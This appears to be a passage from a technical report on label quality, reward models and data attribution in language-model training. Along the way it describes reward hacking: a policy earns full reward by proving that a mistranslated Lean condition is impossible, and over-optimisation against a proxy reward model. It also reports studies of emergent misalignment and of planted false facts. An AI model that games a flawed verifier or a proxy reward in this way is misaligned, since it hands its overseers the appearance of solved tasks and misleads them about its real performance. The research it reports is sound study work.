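Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so a faulty proof can't pass by being long or confidently worded. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. But someone first has to translate the problem into that formal statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches the original problem.

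Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that a real number x equals 7, but the translator mistakenly writes the condition as x² = −1. No real number satisfies this condition, so the statement "if x² = −1, then x = 7" is true, and it would be true with any other number in place of 7. A policy can earn the full reward by showing that the condition is impossible, without doing the intended mathematics.

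Translation can also make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, subtracting 5 from 3 and adding 5 again gives 3. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the result is 5. If a translator uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers, a correct solution may have no valid formal proof, and the policy gets no reward for finding it.

Both kinds of mistake are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors proved mechanically. The findings included statements that were vacuously true, statements that nobody could prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software.

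A faulty translation doesn't always ruin the training signal. One method takes the policy's most common answer to a problem, has it translated into Lean, and rewards it only if the kernel accepts a proof. The precision of this check was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong despite having a kernel-checked proof. Yet one model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it reached with the true answers as the reward. Finding the remaining errors requires comparing each formal statement with the original problem, so the record needs to include both, along with who or what made the translation.

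## When do more labels make up for worse ones?

A developer with a fixed budget can often choose between a few good labels and many poor ones. The right choice depends on the kind of mistakes in the poor labels, since a large dataset averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

### The cost of random mistakes

Count a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and suppose that perfect labels for some kind of pair would average m. If random mistakes flip a share e of the labels, the average becomes

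(1 − e)m − em = (1 − 2e)m.

The signal shrinks to a fraction 1 − 2e of its original size, but the labels vary about as much as before. Averaging n labels reduces that variation only in proportion to 1/√n. To see the smaller signal equally clearly, the developer therefore needs more labels by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2e)².

InstructGPT's agreement rate of about 73% implies an error rate of 0.16. That error rate leaves 68% of the signal and requires 2.2 times as many labels.

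| Share of labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed, compared with perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The same factor appears in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), in a formal bound on how many labels a classifier needs. For a verifier that makes both kinds of error equally often, 1 − 2e is also the J from the previous section. If noisy labels cost a hundredth as much as perfect ones, they are better value up to an error rate of 45%.

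This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that mistakes cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose annotators err on 10% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of the pairs are hard. The average error rate is still 16%, but the easy pairs need only 1.6 times as many labels, while the hard ones need 25 times as many. A developer who plans around the average will collect far too few labels for the hard pairs.

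### Three opinions on one pair, or three pairs?

Developers often ask three annotators to judge each pair and keep the majority verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

At e = 0.16, the majority label is wrong for 6.9% of pairs, so voting removes more than half of the mistakes. The developer now needs only 1.34 times as many pairs as with perfect labels, but pays for three judgements on each. That makes 4.0 judgements for every one needed with perfect labels, compared with 2.2 without voting. Voting takes more judgements at any error rate, but it can still save money if the pairs are expensive, for example because an expert writes the prompts. At e = 0.16, voting becomes cheaper once preparing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as one judgement.

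*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers. On a fixed budget, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, provided the annotators are good enough. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that networks trained on each example's majority label beat networks trained on all the raw labels. This doesn't contradict Khetan's result, because both networks used the same labels for the same examples, so voting didn't reduce the number of examples.

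Voting also throws away information. A unanimous vote and a two-to-one split become the same label, even though the split suggests a less clear answer. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts that a model trained on majority votes will have less accurate confidence, and that this gets worse as more people vote. A developer can avoid this by keeping the two-to-one split as a soft label of 0.67, like those in Constitutional AI.

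### An error that doesn't average out

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to the old model's, and the true rate is close to 50%. Human labels cost $5 each and have no systematic error. AI labels cost $0.01 each but overstate that rate by 5 percentage points on average.

The expected squared error of an estimate from n labels is the squared bias plus the sampling variance:

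b² + p(1 − p)/n.

With p near 0.5, this is 0.25/n for human labels and 0.0025 + 0.25/n for AI labels. The table gives the square root, which is the typical size of the error.

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | 15.8 points | 5,000 | 5.0 points |
| $500 | 100 | 5.0 points | 50,000 | 5.0 points |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 500,000 | 5.0 points |
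| $50,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5,000,000 | 5.0 points |

The AI labels are the better choice for a quick, rough answer. Beyond about 100 human labels, or $500, the human estimate is more accurate than an estimate from any number of AI labels.

The assumption that people have no systematic error is generous. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists several human biases, including deference to authority and a tendency to overlook misinformation. If the human labels had a systematic error of 2 points, they would overtake the AI labels at 119 labels instead of 100, and with an error of 5 points they would never overtake them.

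A developer also can't assume that the biases of several judges or prompts will cancel out. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge assessed answers to questions about videos after seeing example verdicts. It accepted too many answers when most of the examples were acceptances, but its acceptance rate stayed close to the human one when most were rejections. Averaging the results from the two prompts would only halve the error.

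### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. The developer has the judge label a large set of pairs, then has both people and the judge label a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge is off on average, and the developer subtracts that from the large-scale result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

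θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j),

where p̂ is the judge's result on the large set, m is the size of the sample, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the judge's and the human's labels for pair j, with 1 for the new model and 0 for the old.

In the example above, suppose the judge prefers the new model in 55% of 5,000 pairs. On a sample of 100 other pairs, the judge prefers the new model 56 times and people prefer it 51 times. The judge's rate on the sample is 5 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 5 = 50%.

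The correction removes the bias on average, whatever the sample sizes. The variance that remains is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − b²)/m,

where p is now the judge's average result, n is the size of the large set, D is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human disagree, and b is the judge's bias. With disagreement on 15% of pairs, the typical error is 3.9 points, at a cost of $551. Human labels alone would need about 164 pairs, or $820, to be as accurate.

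The saving depends on how often the judge agrees with people on individual pairs. If it disagrees with them on more than about a quarter, the correction adds so much variance that the developer would do better to ignore the judge. ChatGPT's 72% agreement with human labels, mentioned earlier, wouldn't be enough. A later version of the method, PPI++, deals with this by giving the AI labels less weight when they are less informative.

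The human-labelled sample also has to be random. A developer that sends only the hard pairs to people, as in *Hybrid Preferences*, would measure the judge's error on hard pairs and apply the correction to every pair. The method also doesn't correct individual labels. A developer can use it to estimate that the judge favours the new model by 5 points, but a reward model trained on the same AI labels would still learn to reward whatever features of those answers led the judge to favour them.

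### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Random labeling mistakes do little harm to reward models if the only measure is how often the models pick the better answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% when the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety.

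Accuracy may not reflect all of the damage, though. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. This follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A 95% of the time, the reward model should give A a lead of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces A's share of the choices to 86% and its lead to 1.8 points. A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change, but the reward is now weaker relative to the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, especially on ambiguous prompts, where mistakes are more common.

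Label errors seem to do more harm in training with verifiable rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports worse performance when 20–30% of the reference answers were wrong, and finds no safe error rate. One likely reason is that every attempt at a problem is graded against the same wrong answer, so extra attempts can't average out the mistake.

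### What human checking added in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested quantity against quality on a much larger scale, using 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by models. Fewer than 20 annotators, later joined by some of the researchers, checked a small part by hand over about nine months. The paper reports that they checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but at the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week, the total would be closer to 100,000.

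The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with the same basic steps.

1. Annotators verify some pairs, using a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They may consult chatbots but have to make the final decision themselves. The team calls the results gold labels.
2. The team trains a reward model on "silver" labels, which come from language models, and tests it on the gold pairs.
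3. For each gold pair, it looks for similar pairs that nobody has checked. If the reward model gave the better answer a probability p of 0.5 or less, the team retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combines their votes.

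The second stage needed no new human labels. The team trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone, then kept an unchecked pair only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. In all, the team kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

The best reward model trained on those pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Adding discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Similarly, in *RLTHF* (2025), reversing the 20–25% of human labels that a model flagged as wrong led to better policies, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

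In an early version of the Skywork dataset, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than training on the small starting set alone. But a reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The table compares reward models after eight rounds of the first stage.

| Treatment of the collected pairs | Average score |
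|---|---|
| No checking | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 |

In a separate test, most of the benefit of human annotation came from giving annotators the means to check the answers. The starting model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, a gain smaller than the differences the team had measured between comparable sets of pairs. With search engines, language models and detailed guidelines for each pair, annotators raised it to 74.2.

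The benchmarks' labels are mostly synthetic or automatically generated, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people will like the result. For this reason, the team also used its reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, which then averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks. The best result with one of the team's older reward models was 34.4. The weak results without human guidance may be out of date, because the team couldn't afford to label everything with the strongest reasoning models of 2025, and today's are much better.

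The team puts its own costs at $0.10 to $0.70 per human-verified pair. For planning, it suggests assuming $0.50 for a verified pair, $0.05 for a model label guided by human examples and $0.01 for an automatic check. At those prices, $50,000 would buy 50,000 verified pairs, 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million automatic checks together.

### How small can a good dataset be?

Earlier results had raised hopes that a very small dataset would be enough. In 2023, researchers at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and called it LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment". People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge from text prediction, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. This was plausible for chat in 2023,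 but a thousand examples can't cover the long coding tasks and difficult reasoning for which developers now train models.

HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in 2024, is similar evidence for preferences. It had only about 10,000 pairs of answers, all rated by people, yet a 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on it led RewardBench at the time. But it did less well in the Skywork team's comparison, which kept the reward model the same and trained it on one public dataset at a time. HelpSteer2 gave an average of 63.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for its larger successor, HelpSteer3. Training on all the popular public datasets together gave 68.9, slightly less than the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

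Model size also seems to matter. A 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on an extended version of HelpSteer2 averaged 71.6 on the same benchmarks. A large model may already contain most of the knowledge required to judge an answer and need only a few thousand careful labels to learn which qualities count.

### Why stronger training needs better labels

So far, the reward model has only had to choose between two given answers. But a policy trained hard against it will learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is called over-optimisation.

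Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured it in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the truth, the "gold" reward, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward first rose and then levelled off or fell. When they picked the best of n answers according to the proxy, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

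gain = αd − βd², where d = √K and K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

K is the KL divergence from the original policy, and β is larger for a worse proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The next table uses invented values, with α = 1 for both proxies.

| Answers to choose from | Gain with a good proxy (β = 0.05) | Gain with a poor proxy (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 2.43 | 0.83 |

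With four answers to choose from, the poor proxy is nearly as useful as the good one. With 8,192 answers, the good proxy gives almost three times the gain, and the poor one does worse than it did with 148. A developer who tests a cheap dataset with light optimisation may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the effect of adding more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, the best possible gain grows roughly as

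√(min(log M, K)).

Choosing a good answer is like picking the largest of N random draws from a bell curve, and the largest draw grows only as √(2 log N). M comparisons give a developer information about at most 2M answers, so the labels can't support a better choice than the best of those. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the labels provide no more information for further optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model as the truth. They trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With clean labels, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained only about half. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well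 as √log M. Returns diminish quickly on either curve. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √log M by less than 3%.

The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, although the fit was slightly looser. These mistakes did less harm than mistakes spread evenly across all pairs, because the simulated annotators erred mostly on pairs that were nearly tied. The experiment also had no systematic error, since the model that supplied the labels also served as the ground truth. If that model had a bias that people don't share, more labels would have made the proxy reproduce the bias more accurately. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human labels or train a policy, and they name both as next steps.

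According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger reward models led to higher gold scores, while the size of the policy had little effect in the two sizes tested. Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers also help, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gains get smaller with each round. The same survey cautions that an evaluator that reasons better isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

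### Getting more from each expert judgement

A developer can also ask experts for more than a score, such as a written critique. In Ye and Benton's story-writing and research-planning experiments, described earlier, a weak grader learned from critiques written by a stronger Claude model, which acted as the expert.

They first measured the largest improvement they could get by having the expert score every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The table shows how much of that improvement cheaper methods achieved.

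| How the grader learned from critiques | Task | Share of the full improvement | Expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rubric in its prompt | Stories | 35% | 50 times fewer |
| A rubric in its prompt | Research plans | 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | Stories | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | Research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

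The rubric added nothing on research plans, because the same grader achieved 39% with an ordinary prompt as long as the researchers stopped training before quality fell.

A grader that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that also saw the expert's score and the reasoning behind it. This is useful because people often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to give it a consistent mark out of 100. But even with the 50-fold saving, the method required about 3,000 critiques, or 1,500 hours of a human specialist's time at half an hour each. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

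### Training without outside labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and had a model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set the score

U = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests the labels follow one concept, such as mathematical correctness. The second term rules out simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without it, the model could sometimes get a high score by giving every example the same label. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

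On grade-school mathematics, models trained on these labels reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, models trained with the method scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from single human annotators.

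Accuracy didn't fully explain these results. When Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels to match the accuracy of the model's own labels, the noisy labels worked much less well. The researchers suspect that the model's labels were easier to learn because they fit how the model already represented the task.

They also used 5,000 unlabelled comparisons to build a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained an assistant with it. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the result doesn't show which one people would prefer. When the researchers tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. The unsupervised one was more accurate only when the human dataset had 512 labels.

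The method works only for concepts that are already natural to the model. To test this limit, Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, then used the method to pick the better of two poems. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the task suggested that preference.

A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a different pattern that is also coherent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels, or labels only from easier tasks. They didn't run Internal Coherence Maximization, but they included a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. They identified three conditions that make such methods unreliable.

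- **Another feature stands out more than the truth.** When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
- **Nearly all the examples belong to one class.** Methods that learned from computer commands of which at least 99% were safe were poor at recognising malicious ones.
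- **Some questions have no answer the model could know.** The methods were about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics.

The political example is a systematic error, so adding more statements would only produce more labels for political leaning. Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure can go unnoticed because there are no correct labels to compare the results with. A few hundred human judgements on a random sample would probably expose it, but these methods are most needed for tasks that people can't judge reliably.

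## How can a signal be traced from its source to a model's behaviour?

To find out where a systematic error in its model came from, a developer may need to trace a dataset back to its sources or find the training examples that led to a behaviour. If outsiders doubt its account, it may also have to prove that it trained on the data it declared. These tasks need different evidence, and a developer can succeed at one and fail at the others.

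### From a dataset back to its sources

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Some of the collections included preference data, such as Anthropic's 2022 dataset and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The team, which included legal experts, recorded who had made each dataset, where the text came from and which licence applied.

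Finding the licence took the most work. The team collected every licence mentioned on GitHub, in papers and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It then looked for one the creators had given to the data itself, because a licence in a code repository may cover only the software. If a dataset had several licences, the team applied the strictest terms.

More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified", and the team's research reduced this to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the team assigned, and the site's label was often more permissive than the creators intended. A later version of the audit, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

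The corrected licences are still only what the creators reported. Many creators assume they own their datasets, although the text may come from websites or from another company's model. Longpre and colleagues mention WizardCoder, a model released for commercial use even though OpenAI's terms appeared to forbid this for the OpenAI outputs in its training data. A developer has to know a dataset's lineage as well as its licence to notice such a conflict.

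*Tracing the Roots* (Li et al., April 2026) automates the search for dataset lineage. It builds on *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform from the same laboratory that compares more than 120 post-training datasets and displays their ancestry. The study starts from 83 widely used datasets and sends each one through a series of language-model agents.

1. The system checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and works out when it first appeared.
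2. One agent reads the dataset's description page and looks for related papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents fetch them.
3. Further agents identify the datasets that went into this one, leaving out any that the documents mention only as a benchmark or a comparison. For each source they record how the creators used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence level.
4. Another agent merges duplicate names and removes impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. People review the links with low confidence.
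5. Each source then goes through the same process, until the system reaches datasets with no known ancestors or ones released before 2020.

The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general ones, because creators of mathematics datasets keep rewriting and extending the same few collections. The demonstrations for Tülu 3 had a depth of eight.

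The graph showed duplication that was not apparent from the datasets' names. One collection, open-instruct-v1, included the self_instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca, which drew on it. Exact matching of instruction, input and output showed that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. A developer who trains on it without removing the duplicates accidentally gives some examples extra weight. Redundancy was above 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets, and exact matching would miss any reworded copies.

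Test questions spread along the same links. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, didn't list the benchmark Omni-MATH among its sources, but it contained 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 problems, or 37.95%. They came from two other datasets, which contained 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, also contained 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model trained on UltraFeedback may do well on TruthfulQA partly because its training data included the questions.

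Lineage has an advantage over comparing texts because a link between datasets survives when someone rewrites the examples. But the link shows only that one dataset contributed to another, so Li and colleagues still had to compare the examples to find out how many test questions had leaked.

The method also depends on what creators publish. If a company trains on a competitor's outputs and doesn't mention it, no agent can find the connection in the documentation. Language models can also invent links or misread a vague phrase such as "based on". When a description doesn't explain how a source was used, the system may record the source as directly included, even if the creators only took ideas from it. Human review catches some mistakes, but a wrong link that an agent reports with high confidence would go through unchecked.

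### From a behaviour back to examples

Even a complete record of a model's lineage doesn't show which training examples led to a particular behaviour. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a model's parameters contain no links back to the training data. The direct way to test an example is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for every example would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics.

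The idea is to give one example z slightly more weight in training and ask how some measure of behaviour f would change. Suppose θ* is the set of parameters that minimises the average training loss. Adding weight ε to the loss L of example z moves the minimum a little. At the new minimum, the gradient (the slope in every direction) must again be zero:

∇(average loss) + ε∇L(z) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so the parameters move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by the gradient of f turns this movement into a change in behaviour:

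influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

- ∇L(z, θ*) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase the loss on z fastest. The minus sign reverses it, because training reduces the loss.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement in directions where the rest of the data already holds the parameters firmly in place.
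- ∇f(θ*)ᵀ measures how much the behaviour changes as each parameter changes.

A very small model shows the error in this approximation. Three annotators give an answer scores of 1, 2 and 6, and the model has one parameter θ, which it fits by minimising the average of ½(θ − score)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. If f is θ, the score of 6 has an influence of −(3 − 6) = 3. Removing one of three examples means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2, but the mean of the remaining scores is 1.5. In a dataset of thousands, the error from removing one example would be much smaller, but it can be large when a developer removes a whole group.

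For language models, the Hessian is the main obstacle. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, fine-tuned a reward model with LoRA, which left about 42 million adjustable values. A Hessian for those alone would have 42 million rows and as many columns, and would take up around seven million gigabytes at four bytes per number.

Min and colleagues therefore used an approximation that replaces the inverse with dot products between the examples' gradients. Each gradient still took up 160 megabytes, and the gradients for all 15,000 of their preference pairs took up 2.4 terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving the dot products, reducing the total to about four gigabytes.

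The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of large neural networks, where two training runs on the same data can produce quite different parameters. The resulting scores are estimates that need an experimental check.

#### Finding suspicious preference labels

Min and colleagues defined f as the reward model's loss on a small validation set, so a preference pair with a positive influence made the reward model worse. The validation set determines what counts as worse. To search for annotators' bias towards long answers, they used a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise. To search for sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful without flattering the user.

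The researchers planted biases by reversing 6.56% of the training labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Influence scores were better at finding the reversed labels than GPT-4o or several outlier-detection methods.

In a second test, on Anthropic's original labels, people checked 100 of the pairs with suspicious scores and judged 47 to be wrongly labelled. But Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, so a random sample would contain many disputed labels too. Influence scores are therefore better for choosing which pairs to check again than for deleting labels automatically.

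#### Removing examples and training again

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested their scores by retraining in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test prompts, which included questions about its views on humans and requests for help with a household emergency.

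To define f, the researchers sampled the model's answers, had a judge score how misaligned each one was, and calculated which parameter changes would make the misaligned answers more likely. They then ranked the training examples, removed a fifth of them and fine-tuned the original model again. They repeated this 12 times for each choice of examples, varying the starting values of the LoRA correction and the order of the data.

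| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The least harmful fifth, according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

The scores were informative, since removing equally large groups of examples had opposite effects. The WildGuard classifier also labelled all the examples as harmful, but removing the ones it rated worst made no significant difference. The ranking didn't depend on using the exact test questions, because the results were much the same when the researchers calculated it from half of the questions and tested the model on all of them.

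The filtering was a weak fix, though. A model trained without the highest-scoring 20% of examples still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. One reason is that the examples were largely interchangeable. Training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Almost any few hundred examples would have caused the behaviour, so it makes little sense to ask which one did.

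The scores were also specific to each model. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds gave scores that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. A developer therefore can't calculate the scores once on a model that needs little compute and rely on them for another.

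Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples mattered more. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but selecting for those qualities worked less well than selecting by the scores.

#### Cheaper methods and stubborn behaviours

Some newer methods avoid the Hessian. They use a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as "harmful" from the model's internal activity, and score each training example by how strongly it points towards that concept. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that some probe methods are a simplified form of an influence function and can filter data for safety about as well, while running 20 times as fast. In one test on a public dataset of conversations, *Concept Influence* kept the 5% of the data that a probe rated safest. A model trained on that 5% was as capable as one trained on all the data and gave fewer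 harmful answers.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied probes to preference data. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained OLMo 2 7B by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model learned to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the pairs the probe had flagged and retraining significantly reduced this behaviour.

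Attribution works best when a limited group of examples teaches something specific. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in the training data, such as the claim that caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada instead of Italy. Removing the ten examples ranked most influential for each fact and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. Developers have also traced real problems this way. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information from fictional stories about misaligned AI.

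General habits are much harder to trace. The Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes tests of probes, judges and influence functions for choosing which demonstrations to remove from an OLMo model's training data. On most behaviours, no method did better than removing demonstrations at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the demonstrations contained "valid" along with "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% that the methods selected didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

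The same methods did find the harmful examples when the researchers mixed bad advice into good data, so faulty software alone doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the earlier model already had most of these habits and almost any fine-tuning could bring them out. The post reports that training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the general assistant-like behaviours. In such a case, the model had learned the habit before it saw the example that triggered it.

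#### Matching text

A simpler approach is to look for the model's words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in the training data, which lets a program look up a phrase quickly.

For each word in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest passage that starts at that word and also appears in the training data. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an answer about Celine Dion yields several matches, including the phrase "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The user can open the documents that contain each phrase.

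Small changes break these matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's, because each new name split the text into short fragments that occur in many documents.

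Text matching and influence functions measure different things. A match is firm evidence that the words were in the training data, but the model might have produced them without training on that document. If the match is in a preference pair, the words may come from the rejected answer, which training was meant to discourage. Text matching would also miss the source of the behaviour in the subliminal learning experiments, where training on lists of numbers gave a model a preference for owls.

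### Proving which dataset a developer used

All these methods require the real training data, and an outside auditor has to take the developer's word that the data is real. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a way for a developer to prove that it used a particular dataset without showing the data to anyone.

The first component is a commitment to the dataset's exact contents, which the developer makes with a hash function. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The developer hashes each example's input and label together with metadata such as the source and licence. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating the process until only one, called the root, remains. Changing a single label anywhere in the dataset would change the root. To show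 that one example belongs to a set of 200,000, the developer needs to reveal only about 18 other fingerprints.

The second component is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

1. Before training, the developer publishes the root of the dataset, a fingerprint of the starting model and a fingerprint of the training plan. The plan includes the optimiser's settings and any limits on the data, such as a maximum share of medical examples.
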